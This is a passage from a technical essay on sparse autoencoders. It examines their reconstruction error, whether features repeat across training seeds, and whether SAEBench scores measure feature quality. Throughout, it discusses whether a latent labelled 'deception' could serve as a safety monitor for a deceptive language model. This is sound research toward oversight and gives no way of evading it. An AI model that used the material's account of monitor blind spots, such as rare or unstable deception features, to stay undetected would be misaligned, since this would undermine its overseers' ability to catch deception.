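where e is the error term, and any explanation that mentions only latents is an explanation of x̂. For the GPT-4 SAE, the part of the model's performance that depends on e is the difference between a model with GPT-4's pretraining compute and one with a tenth of it. Larger SAEs would shrink e, though perhaps not to nothing. When Gao and colleagues fitted a curve to the normalised error of their GPT-4 SAEs as compute increased, it levelled off at 0.09. They suggest that activations may contain other kinds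 of structure, or plain noise, that a sparse sum does not capture.

Averages also hide the loss of rare features. Suppose that 20 features of similar strength are active on a typical token, and that one feature fires on only one token in 100,000. That feature contributes about one part in two million of the variance, so an SAE could explain 99.9999% of the variance and still omit it. Deception by a model may be similarly rare. A developer who wants to know whether the dictionary has lost it should therefore measure fidelity on the passages where it occurs, for instance by splicing in the reconstruction and computing the KL divergence on those passages alone. A large value would show that e contains something the model uses there. A small value would show that x̂ has kept what the model needs, but would not show which latents carry it or whether the one labelled "deception" is among them.

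## Reliability: whether the same features come back

Suppose a developer finds a latent labelled "deception", retrains the SAE from a different random starting point, and finds nothing like it in the new dictionary. She could not have predicted this from fidelity scores, since both SAEs may reconstruct the activations equally well. How much this counts against the label depends on what she changed between the runs and what she took the label to mean.

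### Repetitions and changes of instrument

Since a retest of a trained SAE is uninformative, parallel forms are the better model. Training an SAE from a new random seed resembles writing a second form of a test to the same specification: the language model, layer, text, width and sparsity stay the same, and only the initial weights differ. Nobody thinks that a language model's concepts depend on the initial weights of an SAE that someone trains on it later, so this is the cleanest repetition available. (Internal consistency, another standard kind of reliability, compares the questions within one test. It has no counterpart for a single latent, which is a test with one question.)

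Retraining on a fresh sample of text also counts as a repetition if the sample is as large as the original and comes from the same source. Retraining on a much smaller sample doesn't count, because it produces a less fully trained SAE, and comparing that with the original shows how much training the SAE needs. Changing the width, sparsity or design produces a different instrument. A dictionary with four times as many latents can represent finer distinctions, so it can disagree with a smaller one without either being wrong. Agreement between different designs is convergent evidence, but it is weak because all SAEs are built on the assumption that activations are sparse sums of directions.

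Studies differ in what a new seed changes. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the initial weights and gave every SAE the same data in the same order. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, let the seed change the order of the data as well. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that all the SAEs in Gemma Scope, a public collection trained on the Gemma 2 models, started from the same seed. If two of those SAEs have similar features, the shared seed may be part of the reason, which would be method variance.

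### How researchers count agreement

The latents of an SAE come in no particular order. Shuffling them doesn't change the function the SAE computes, as long as each encoder row moves with its decoder direction. To compare two dictionaries, we therefore have to decide which of their latents correspond. The usual tool is the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity.

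Song and colleagues average the similarities of the paired latents and call the result the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC). For two dictionaries with m decoder directions each, aᵢ and bⱼ,

PW-MCC = (1/m) max_π Σᵢ |cos(aᵢ, b_π(i))|

where π ranges over all one-to-one pairings. Despite the name, each term is a cosine between two directions, and the formula does not involve activations at all.

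Paulo and Belrose count pairs instead of averaging them. They run the algorithm twice, once on decoder directions and once on encoder rows, and call a latent shared if both runs pick the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, score each latent separately. They train N + 1 SAEs, take one as the anchor, and compute a reappearance rate for each of its latents:

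p̂ᵢ = (number of the other N SAEs that have a decoder direction with cosine ≥ 0.7 to dᵢ) / N

Two anchor latents can share a partner here, but one-to-one matching gave nearly the same results. They call a latent stable if its rate is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05.

Because PW-MCC is an average, dictionaries with the same PW-MCC can differ in how many latents reach the threshold. If every pair has a cosine of 0.69, the PW-MCC is 0.69 and no latent reaches the threshold. If half the pairs have a cosine of 1 and the other half 0.38, the PW-MCC is still 0.69, but half the latents reach the threshold.

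The threshold is also lenient, since a cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of about 45.6 degrees. In the parent–child example, the true child direction c and the mixed direction (p + c)/√2 are 45 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.707. If one run learned the child and another learned the mixture, the two would count as the same feature.

Chance agreement depends on the number of dimensions. For a random direction in 768 dimensions, the best match among 16,384 other random directions typically has an absolute cosine of about 0.15. With 16 directions in 8 dimensions, it is about 0.68. One-to-one matching gives a somewhat lower average because each direction can be used only once. Even so, the 0.63 that a ReLU SAE scored in Song and colleagues' 8-dimensional test is probably not far above chance. *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies SAEs to neural networks that solve equations from physics, reports the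 matched cosine for two random dictionaries as a reference. Other studies would be easier to interpret if they also reported this value.

### Directions and scores

These measures compare directions, not scores, so none of them is a reliability coefficient. A latent's scores are its activations, which only the encoder determines, so two latents can have identical decoder directions and activate on different texts. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes how a latent in a TopK SAE can have the right decoder direction but almost never fire for its feature, because other latents have larger pre-activations and take the k places.

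In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) built an extreme test case by moving the encoder rows of SAEs trained on image models to other latents, leaving every decoder direction in place. All the decoder cosines stayed at 1, but no pair passed a test of whether removing one latent changes the network's output in nearly the same way as removing its partner. Among ordinary matched pairs from separately trained SAEs, between 12% and 70% passed, depending on the model, layer and width.

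Correlating matched latents' activations over the same inputs would come closer to what psychologists mean by reliability. Choi and colleagues report this correlation alongside the decoder cosine. Their results for CLIP, an image model, average over three seeds:

| SAE design | Mean decoder cosine | Mean correlation of activations |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| TopK | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| BatchTopK | 0.48 | 0.44 |
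| Matryoshka | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| ConSDL | 0.78 | 0.74 |

ConSDL, the researchers' own design, searches for a good sparse code for each input separately, whereas an ordinary SAE makes a single pass through its encoder. Matching Pursuit ranks second in the table on directions but next to last on activations, so a researcher who looked only at directions would greatly overestimate how well its activations repeat.

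Activation correlation has weaknesses too. Latents are silent on nearly every token, so a few strong activations can dominate the result. It also ignores overall strength: a latent that always fires at half its partner's level still correlates perfectly with it. Li uses a measure that takes direction, timing and strength into account together. Take the squared difference between two matched latents' contributions to the reconstruction, zd and z′d′, sum it over many tokens, and divide by the squared size of the first latent's contributions:

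Σ‖z′d′ − zd‖² / Σ‖zd‖² = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine between the two decoder directions, ρ is the cosine between the two lists of activations, and r is the ratio of the lists' lengths. The error is zero only if all three equal 1. Even with c = 0.95, ρ = 0.9 and r = 1, the error is 0.29, which exceeds Li's limit of 0.25 for a good match.

In some SAEs, features with similar decoder directions also have similar activations. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared two SAEs on GPT-2, a small early language model. Among feature pairs with a decoder cosine above 0.5, the cosine accounted for 87% of the variance in activation similarity. Decoder cosine takes less compute than comparing activations and is a reasonable substitute in some cases, but the table shows that this has to be checked for each SAE design.

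### What happens when the seed changes

Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on a feedforward layer of Pythia-160M, a small open model. SAEs trained from two random seeds shared only 42% of their latents. The overlap was 30% for Llama 3 8B, a larger model, with about 131,000 latents. The cosine similarities fell into a high group and a low group, so most latents had either a close counterpart in the other SAE or nothing similar. When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of latents still appeared in only one, and the curve they fitted to this share levels off above zero. Longer training increased the overlap, while using more latents, or more active latents per token, reduced it.

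Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and different initial weights. The mean reappearance rate was about 0.75, with 52% of latents stable and 10% unstable. The unstable latents fired less than half as often as the stable ones, and their labels more often involved substrings, capital letters or punctuation. The researchers removed four unstable latents for every stable one to make up for the difference in frequency, but removing the unstable latents still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. Training on up to 10 billion tokens reduced the unstable share to about 8%, where it levelled off.

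For TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M, Song and colleagues obtained a PW-MCC of about 0.80. The average cosine similarity rose from 0.51 for the rarest latents to 0.96 for the most frequent. This is a concern for safety monitoring, since a latent for the model's own deception might well be rare.

The studies disagree about which design gives the most repeatable features. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, 81% of a ReLU SAE's latents were stable, compared with 52% for a TopK SAE with about the same L0. Paulo and Belrose also found ReLU more repeatable. Song and colleagues found TopK more repeatable, perhaps partly because their ReLU SAEs had many latents that rarely fired, which lower an average over the whole dictionary. Repeatability is a poor basis for choosing between designs. The highly stable ReLU SAE explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK, and the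 ReLU design recovered true directions badly in one version of SynthSAEBench.

### How much data the features need

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared reference SAEs trained on 500 million tokens with SAEs trained on a random 1%, 5% or 10% as much data. For BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2B, the latents' directions were still changing a great deal when reconstruction had almost stopped improving. Reconstruction was only modestly worse than the reference at 5 million tokens and very close to it at 25 million. But by Paulo and Belrose's strict criterion, only 2.2% of latents matched the reference at 5 million tokens, 16.9% at 25 million and 28.9% at 50 million.

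A weaker criterion, which requires only that encoder and decoder matching give the same partner, yielded 67% even at 5 million tokens, when the mean decoder cosine was 0.45. Some of that agreement may arise because the SAEs started from the same weights. In two of three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print from their ReLU SAEs, the matched latents have the same index in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the initial weights were independent. If the SAEs did start from the same weights, the low figures under the strict criterion are more surprising.

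To interpret the 28.9%, we would also want to know what percentage of their latents two SAEs share when both are trained on 500 million tokens and only the seed differs. If they shared 35%, for example, the SAE trained on 50 million tokens would match the reference nearly as well as a full rerun with a new seed would.

### Why the figures are not comparable

| Study | SAEs | What changed | What the figure measures | Result |
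|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, about 131,000 latents | Initial weights | Latents with the same partner in both matchings and both cosines ≥ 0.7 | 30% |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, 16,384 latents | Training run | Mean cosine of matched decoder directions | 0.80 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 16,384 latents | Initial weights | Mean share of other runs with a decoder cosine ≥ 0.7 | 0.75 |
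| Ghosh and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | 50 million tokens against 500 million | As for Paulo and Belrose | 29% |

The 0.80 is an average cosine, so it does not mean that 80% of features came back. Song and colleagues also report that about 83% of matched pairs have a cosine above 0.58. The share that would pass the strict criterion must be lower, but their breakdown does not show by how much. They chose the settings that gave each design its highest PW-MCC, so their figure describes what TopK can achieve with tuning. The Llama dictionary is also eight times as wide as theirs, and that difference alone should reduce the overlap.

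The word "stable" also means different things in different studies. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adopts the 0.7 threshold from Gerasimov and colleagues, but in its main experiments it compares each anchor with only two other seeds and counts a latent as stable if it reappears in both. A latent with a true reappearance rate of 0.75 would pass that test 56% of the time, but would almost never pass one that requires it to reappear in 95% of 95 other runs.

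### Dictionaries of different sizes

Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 latents. Of the 1,536 latents in the second smallest SAE, 657 had no close match in the smallest. One of these fires on the phrase "make sure", and its cosine similarity with its nearest neighbours in the smallest SAE is only about 0.3. Adding such latents to the smaller SAE tends to improve its reconstruction, so they carry information that it lacked. Adding latents that have a close match tends to make the reconstruction worse, because the SAE then represents the same thing twice.

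Larger dictionaries also combine concepts that smaller ones represent separately. An SAE can represent three colours and three shapes with six latents, with two active for each object. With nine latents, it can give each combination, such as "blue square", its own latent, so only one needs to be active. Sparsity therefore favours the combinations. To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of a large one. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people and Germany. The breakdown is only approximate, since the second SAE explained 55% of the variance in the directions.

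One dictionary may have a "blue square" latent where another has a "blue" latent. Training might still reproduce each dictionary exactly from seed to seed, so this difference is not evidence of unreliability. It is evidence against treating either dictionary as the list of the model's units.

### When a concept has several valid bases

Disagreement between seeds is harder to dismiss, because the training setup is the same, but it is not always error. Suppose a model represents the day of the week as a position on a circle, which lies in a plane. One SAE covers the plane with decoder directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another uses directions at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Each dictionary can express every point in the plane as a sum of at most two neighbouring directions with non-negative strengths. Both SAEs can therefore reconstruct the day exactly, and they do so equally sparsely if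 all positions on the circle are equally common. The nearest directions in the two dictionaries are 60 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.5, so no latent reappears even though both dictionaries span the same plane.

Agreement about the plane can be measured without reference to the latents in it. If P_A and P_B are the matrices that project onto two r-dimensional subspaces, then

overlap = trace(P_A P_B) / r

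is 1 when the subspaces are identical and 0 when they are orthogonal. In the example it is 1. For two random subspaces of a d-dimensional space, it averages r/d.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found shapes of this kind in Llama 3.1 8B, where days of the week form a loop and colours lie on a curved surface. Shifting activations from one value of such a concept to another changed the model's outputs smoothly, so the model seems to use these shapes. The SAEs spread each concept over many partly redundant latents, each active over part of the concept's range, rather than assigning it a small, fixed group. Among the latents for calendar years, some fired on years with the same last digit and others on years in the same decade. Bhalla and colleagues argue that SAEs trained with different seeds can cover the same shape in different but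 equally valid ways. This is a plausible explanation of the seed studies, although the paper's experiments did not compare seeds.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested the idea more directly. For one run, they found the subspace that best fits the decoder directions of its unstable latents. That subspace fitted the unstable latents of other runs nearly as well. They also built artificial data in 32 dimensions, with 80 features in general position and 20 confined to a single plane. The SAEs found the 80 in almost every run, but the 20 had a reappearance rate of only about 0.25, even though the subspace they spanned was similar from run to run. (The uniqueness theorem gives no protection here, because any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent.)

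The result for GPT-2 is weaker than the phrase "reproducible subspace" suggests. The unstable directions have an effective rank (roughly, the number of dimensions they spread over) of about 450 to 500, or 59% to 65% of the 768 available. A subspace of that size contains about 60% of the squared length of a random direction, so considerable overlap is expected by chance. The subspace also combines unstable latents of every kind. The result therefore does not identify a small subspace for days of the week, let alone one for deception, but it does make basis ambiguity a credible mechanism, which is all that Gerasimov and colleagues claim.

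### From unreliable to invalid

In classical test theory, a measure's correlation with any other variable cannot exceed the square root of the measure's reliability. This seems to imply that a deception latent with no counterpart in other runs cannot be measuring deception, because its reliability would be close to zero.

This is a good argument if someone plans to retrain the SAE regularly and keep using the old label for whichever latent matches best, because her score then depends on the whole procedure, including the seed. But the bound assumes that whatever fails to repeat in X is unrelated to Y, which makes it a bad argument against someone who keeps one trained SAE. That assumption can be false for a single trained latent, which may be a good detector that other runs didn't find. Paulo and Belrose describe a latent labeled as abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations.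 Its best match in another run had a cosine similarity of 0.10 and a label about fragments of words, yet the first label predicted where its latent fired well enough to score 0.87 out of 1.

Failure to reappear is stronger evidence against the claim that the latent is a unit of the model. If the model had a single direction for deception and SAEs could reliably find such directions, runs with other seeds should have found it. At least one of those assumptions must be wrong, but it may be the one about SAEs. The SAE may be too small. If a model had 100,000 features and each run correctly found a random 16,384 of them, only about 16% of one dictionary would reappear in another, even though every latent in both matched a real feature. An SAE can also be too large. In an artificial test by Song and colleagues with 160 latents for 80 features, the true directions had an average cosine similarity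 of 0.95 with their best-matching latents, but the PW-MCC between runs was only 0.77 because the runs used their surplus latents differently.

If the model represents deception in a plane or some larger subspace, the argument rules out any single latent as the deception feature, but not the subspace. The developer should then apply the label to the subspace instead. She would have to find that subspace in several runs, show that the overlap is well above r/d, and check that positions within it track deception in new texts. Without these tests, basis ambiguity is only a possible explanation for a latent's failure to recur, and it could equally be offered for a latent that was pure noise.

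### Perfect agreement without learned directions

Features can also be reliable without being valid. Suppose two SAEs have identical frozen decoders with random directions, and only their encoders are trained. Every decoder direction in one SAE has an exact match in the other, so the PW-MCC is 1 and every latent reappears, even though neither SAE has learned any of these directions. Correlating activations might not expose the problem, because both encoders learn to represent the same vectors using the same directions and could easily produce similar codes. If the encoders are also identical and frozen, the correlation is exactly 1.

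If each SAE instead has its own random decoder, with 16,384 latents in 768 dimensions, the PW-MCC falls to about 0.15. The features are no worse than before; the only change is that the decoders no longer share a random seed. Li used separately generated random decoders as a control, and no latent matched into one of them passed the ablation test.

Agreement between ordinary SAEs is better evidence than this, because training could have led them to learn different features. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although many of the automatically written labels still scored well. A latent that returns under new seeds is therefore unlikely to be an accident of initialisation. But it can still be wrong if something biases every run in the same way. Sparsity does this in the parent–child example, where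 every successful run should learn the mixture (p + c)/√2. The training text can also do this. If liars in the text usually whisper, a latent for whispering may return under every seed and be labelled "deception" each time.

Choi and colleagues found that, across their artificial datasets, agreement between seeds correlated 0.90 with recovery of the true directions and 0.99 with recovery of the true activations, which seems to weaken this worry. They recommend consistency as a complementary measure for real models but note that it does not establish recovery by itself. However, the features in their data fired independently, so there was little to make the runs agree on a mixture. Features of language are not independent. For example, a forged invoice is always a deception.

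## Whether benchmark scores measure feature quality

An SAE can reconstruct activations well and learn the same features under every seed even when those features are the wrong ones, so researchers also test SAEs on tasks. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) computed eight scores for more than 200 SAEs of seven designs and found that better reconstruction did not reliably come with better results on other measures. Matryoshka SAEs, for instance, reconstructed less well than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs but led on five of the eight scores at the usual sparsity levels.

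This counts against reconstruction only if the other scores measure feature quality better. Each of those scores also has its own reliability and validity.

### How the scores work

Automated interpretability tests whether a description predicts when a latent fires. For each of 1,000 randomly chosen latents, a language model (GPT-4o mini) reads passages that activate the latent and writes a description. A language model judge then gets the description and 14 new passages. Ten are random, two are among those that activate the latent most strongly, and two come from a sample weighted towards strong activations. The judge predicts which passages activate the latent, and the score is its accuracy. A judge that always answered "no" would score about 0.71, because it would be correct on roughly ten of the 14 passages, so a score of 0.80 is only about 0.09 above that baseline.

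Sparse probing starts from a concept that people have labelled in text, such as the profession in a biography or the sentiment of a review. Researchers average each latent's activation over a passage and pick the k latents whose averages differ most between passages with and without the concept. They then train a logistic regression, a simple classifier, on those k latents alone. The score is the classifier's accuracy on new passages, where random guessing would score 0.5. SAEBench has 35 such tasks from five datasets. A later addition, sae-probes, has 113 datasets and tunes the classifier more carefully.

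Spurious correlation removal (SCR) tests whether a few latents hold a concept that someone wants to remove. Suppose a classifier has to recognise a profession, but everyone with that profession in its training data is a man and everyone else is a woman. It can succeed by reading gender. The researchers set the N latents most associated with gender to zero and test the classifier on people whose gender and profession are unrelated. They compare its accuracy before and after with that of a fair classifier, trained on balanced data:

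SCR = (A_after − A_before) / (A_fair − A_before)

With accuracies of 0.65 before, 0.80 after and 0.95 for the fair classifier, SCR is 0.5.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) tests whether different concepts depend on different latents. The researchers train one classifier for each of four professions, then zero the N latents that matter most to one classifier. TPP is the drop in that classifier's accuracy minus the average drop for the other three. If the nurse classifier's accuracy drops by 0.20 when its latents are zeroed, and the other three drop by 0.05 on average, TPP is 0.15.

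RAVEL tests whether editing latents can change one fact without changing related facts. The researchers train a mask to select latents, then copy the values of those latents from one token to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The cause score measures how often the edit changes the intended attribute, so that the model places Paris in Japan. The isolation score measures how often the edit leaves other attributes unchanged, so that the model still gives French as the language of Paris. The disentanglement score is the average of the two. An edit that changed nothing would score 0 for cause and 1 for isolation, giving a disentanglement score of about 0.5.

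SAEBench's other three scores cover loss recovered, feature absorption and the removal of dangerous biological knowledge.

### Repeating the measurement

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audits the general quality scores in SAEBench, a benchmark Chanin helped write. Chanin first checked whether the scores were repeatable by running each evaluation five times on one public SAE for Gemma-2-2B, with about 65,000 latents, changing only the evaluation's random seed.

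| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | Variation (deviation ÷ mean) | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.722 | 0.009 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| SCR, N = 500 | 0.351 | 0.022 | 6.2% | 0.086 |
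| TPP, N = 50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 23% | 0.083 |

The last column gives the smallest difference that is significant at the 5% level when a researcher evaluates two SAEs once each. It is the standard deviation times √2, because both scores contain noise, times 2.78, the critical value of t when the standard deviation is estimated from five runs. For TPP at N = 50, one SAE would have to score nearly twice as high as the other for the difference to be significant. The standard deviation there was 23%, but it was 18% on a narrower Gemma SAE, and 7% and 6% on SAEs for GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B.

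These percentages understate how much the accuracy scores vary, because random guessing scores 0.5. Measured from 0.5 instead of zero, the score for sparse probing with one latent varies by 0.009/0.222, or about 4%, nearly as much as SCR at N = 10. The sae-probes score still varies by less than 1%.

RAVEL's average score is much more repeatable than the cause and isolation scores it combines. Those two scores have standard deviations of 0.019 and 0.018. If their errors were independent, the average would have a standard deviation of about 0.013, but the actual figure is 0.001. A run that scores higher on cause must therefore score lower on isolation by almost the same amount.

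### Telling similar SAEs apart

Low noise is not the same as reliability. A score can repeat to within 0.5% and still be useless for comparing SAEs that differ by 0.2%. So Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE that differ in one setting, the number of nested dictionary sizes sampled at each training step. Each variant had three training seeds, and Chanin evaluated nine checkpoints of every run. The variance of each score then splits into three parts, and the first part's share behaves much like a reliability coefficient:

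share = V_variant / (V_variant + V_seed + V_checkpoint)

With pure noise, this share would exceed 0.20 less than once in a thousand trials. Only seven of the 34 scores exceeded 0.20. Three were task scores: sae-probes with one latent (0.27), sae-probes with five (0.25) and RAVEL disentanglement (0.25). The other four, which Chanin groups as reconstruction metrics, were squared error, explained variance, the cosine between x and x̂, and the fraction of latents that ever fire. The last of these does not measure reconstruction. Automated interpretability reached 0.16, SCR at N = 10 reached 0.09, and TPP at N = 50 reached 0.05.

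The scores may disagree partly because the SAEs are so similar. If the four variants are about equally good, no valid score should separate them. But SAE developers mostly compare variants of this kind, and they would want the scores to agree. Convergent evidence was modest for SAEs that differed greatly and nearly absent for similar ones. The average rank correlation between pairs of scores was +0.44 on a second set of four SAEs, which Chanin had deliberately made different, and +0.08 on the similar variants.

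Squared error was the steadiest and most discriminating score in the audit. On the deliberately different SAEs, the spread between SAEs was 14 times the fluctuation between checkpoints, compared with five to seven times for sae-probes and less than twice for automated interpretability. On the similar variants, all three seeds gave the same order. This consistency is expected, since squared error needs no judge or classifier and is what training minimises. But a score can separate SAEs consistently without measuring feature quality. Reconstruction got worse as the number of nested sizes increased, as the training objective predicts. Nesting is meant to improve features while making reconstruction somewhat worse, so squared error may rank these variants in the reverse order of their feature quality.

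During training, TPP at N = 50 and above fell on all four SAEs, and SCR at N = 10 fell on both BatchTopK SAEs. Chanin counts this as a failure of the metrics, arguing that a trained SAE must be better than an untrained one. A defender of SCR and TPP could reply that training lowers the loss without necessarily improving the features, and that an SAE may learn to absorb and mix features as it trains. Nobody can settle this on real activations, because nobody knows the true features.

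### Comparing the scores with true quality

On artificial data, the true features are known. Chanin trained 35 SAEs, of five designs at seven sparsity levels, on the 16,384 features of SynthSAEBench and built synthetic versions of SAEBench's probing, TPP and SCR tasks. A probing task, for example, is to detect whether feature 1,347 is firing, or whether features 17 and 1,098 are firing together. Automated interpretability and RAVEL need real text or a real model, so Chanin could not test them this way. The table gives each score's rank correlation with two measures of true quality, the cosine similarity between matched latent and feature directions and the F1 score of latents as detectors of their matched features. Each cell lists the correlations in order for k = 1, 4 and 16 for probing, and for N = 10, 100 and 500 for TPP and SCR.

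| Score | Correlation with true directions | Correlation with true firing |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | +0.70, +0.76, +0.49 | +0.31, +0.46, −0.22 |
| Sparse probing, combinations of features | +0.48, +0.68, +0.87 | +0.47, +0.37, +0.51 |
| TPP | −0.03, +0.46, +0.60 | −0.69, −0.57, −0.49 |
| SCR | +0.65, −0.15, −0.64 | +0.41, −0.34, −0.42 |

Sparse probing comes out best, but Chanin accepts a score if it tracks either measure of quality, and probing tracks directions much better than firing. Because the probe learns its own threshold, it doesn't penalize a latent that fires too often. For a developer who wants to use a deception latent as an alarm, tracking firing matters more, because false alarms are a serious concern. Probing scores also saturate. With 16 latents, almost every SAE detected single features with an accuracy above 0.99, although the average cosine with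 the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

Better SAEs tend to score higher on SCR when N, the number of latents zeroed, is 10, but lower when N is 500. Chanin also built a perfect dictionary, whose latents exactly match the 4,096 most frequent features and their activations. At N = 10, it scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. This may be because N is fixed. If one latent carries the unwanted feature, zeroing ten also destroys nine good ones, which does more damage than zeroing ten latents in a dictionary that spreads the feature over all ten.

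TPP at N = 10 is almost uncorrelated with the true directions, and at every N it is negatively correlated with correct firing. As a control, Chanin computed TPP for rare features that the SAEs were too small to represent. The correlations with true directions should have vanished, but they were higher (+0.42, +0.75 and +0.71) than for the features the SAEs could represent. TPP therefore does not measure how well the SAE has isolated the tested features here.

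The results are less consistent on altered versions of the data, where Chanin trained only five SAEs on each version. SCR at N = 10 ranged from +0.90 to −0.10, and sparse probing of single features ranged from +1.00 to 0.00. Chanin treats the SCR result as a serious failure of that benchmark and attributes the probing result to an irregular relation between quality and sparsity. Five SAEs are too few to firmly support either interpretation. The case against SCR at large N rests on 35 SAEs and is much stronger.

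Karvonen and colleagues had already reported that TPP scores were best at an L0 above 400 and SCR scores were not. This was a warning sign, because they had designed both metrics to test whether small groups of latents isolate concepts. They relied partly on these two scores to conclude that Matryoshka SAEs separate concepts best. That evidence is now doubtful, but their absorption and probing scores support the same conclusion, as does the recovery of true features in SynthSAEBench.

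### SAEs with frozen parts

A valid score should drop sharply when an SAE has had little chance to learn. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on real activations with three handicapped SAEs:

- In the Frozen Decoder version, the decoder directions keep their random starting values and only the encoder learns.
- In the Frozen Encoder version, the encoder directions keep their random values. Chance therefore decides which contexts excite each latent, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.
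- In the Soft-Frozen Decoder version, the decoder directions can move, but whenever one falls below a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction, the training program pulls it back.

The researchers trained these on two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one layer of Llama-3-8B. For BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma, with an L0 of 160, the averages over three seeds were:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, k = 1 | Probing, k = 5 | RAVEL |
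|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

In their summary, Korznikov and colleagues say that the baselines match trained SAEs, with 0.79 against 0.85 for explained variance, 0.87 against 0.90 for automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing with RAVEL. These scores do not all belong to the same baseline. The 0.79 and 0.73 come from the Soft-Frozen Decoder, which is well behind on probing with five latents, and the 0.69 comes from the Frozen Decoder, which is well behind on RAVEL.

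"Match" also overstates the statistical results. Across both models, trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, in 21 of 30 for probing with one latent and in 20 of 30 for RAVEL. With three seeds on each side, a nonsignificant difference is weak evidence that the two perform equally. Some of the ties are also uninformative. On layer 19 of Gemma, trained SAEs scored 0.51 on RAVEL and the frozen ones scored 0.49 to 0.51, but an edit that changes nothing would score about 0.5.

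The Frozen Decoder does well on sparse probing because sparse probing never uses the decoder. Chanin showed this by shuffling the decoder directions of a public Gemma SAE, so that every latent wrote the wrong direction. Sparse probing stayed at 0.86, sae-probes at 0.88 and automated interpretability at 0.79, while RAVEL fell from 0.70 to 0.29, and SCR and TPP fell to about zero. Probing a Frozen Decoder SAE therefore tests only its encoder, which is trained. The Frozen Encoder is the fairer test, and there the probing score falls from 0.72 to 0.64.

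The score does not fall to 0.5, though. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary, since some of its 73,728 latents will correlate with almost any concept by chance. Chanin's results are consistent with this. An SAE with random weights and the same L0 as the trained one scored 0.74 on probing with five latents, so its margin over guessing was about two thirds of the trained SAE's. It scored 0.69 on automated interpretability, roughly what a judge would get by always answering "no".

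Of the baselines, the Soft-Frozen Decoder comes closest to the trained autoencoder and is also the least random. Its constraint, a cosine of at least 0.8 with the starting direction, still lets a latent move substantially toward a true feature. Let r be a latent's starting direction and f a true feature at right angles to it. The direction 0.8r + 0.6f satisfies the constraint and has a cosine of 0.6 with f, whereas the nearest of 73,728 random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.09 with a given feature. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the probability of an arbitrary feature lying within reach of any latent is below 10⁻³¹⁵. That makes full alignment practically impossible, but substantial partial alignment is still possible and may be enough for an edit to work.

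A stricter constraint weakens this reply. When the researchers required each latent's decoder direction to keep a cosine of at least 0.95 with its initial direction, its cosine with any feature orthogonal to that initial direction could be at most 0.31. Explained variance fell to 0.69, but the probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the RAVEL score from 0.73 to 0.68. Neither task score depends much on how far the decoder directions can move, so the scores are weak evidence about those directions.

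Korznikov and colleagues describe their result as a criticism of the metrics, not a verdict on SAEs. They recommend that anyone who proposes a new design also train its frozen versions and report the gap for each score. This is good advice because the gap between 0.72 and 0.64 is much more informative about what an SAE has learned than the 0.72 alone.

### SAEs on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model rather than the SAE in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared each trained model with three random versions. One had the weights from before training. The other two replaced the trained weights with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance, but one of these two kept the trained token embeddings, the vectors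 that represent each token at the input. As a control, they also gave every token in the trained model a new random embedding each time it occurred.

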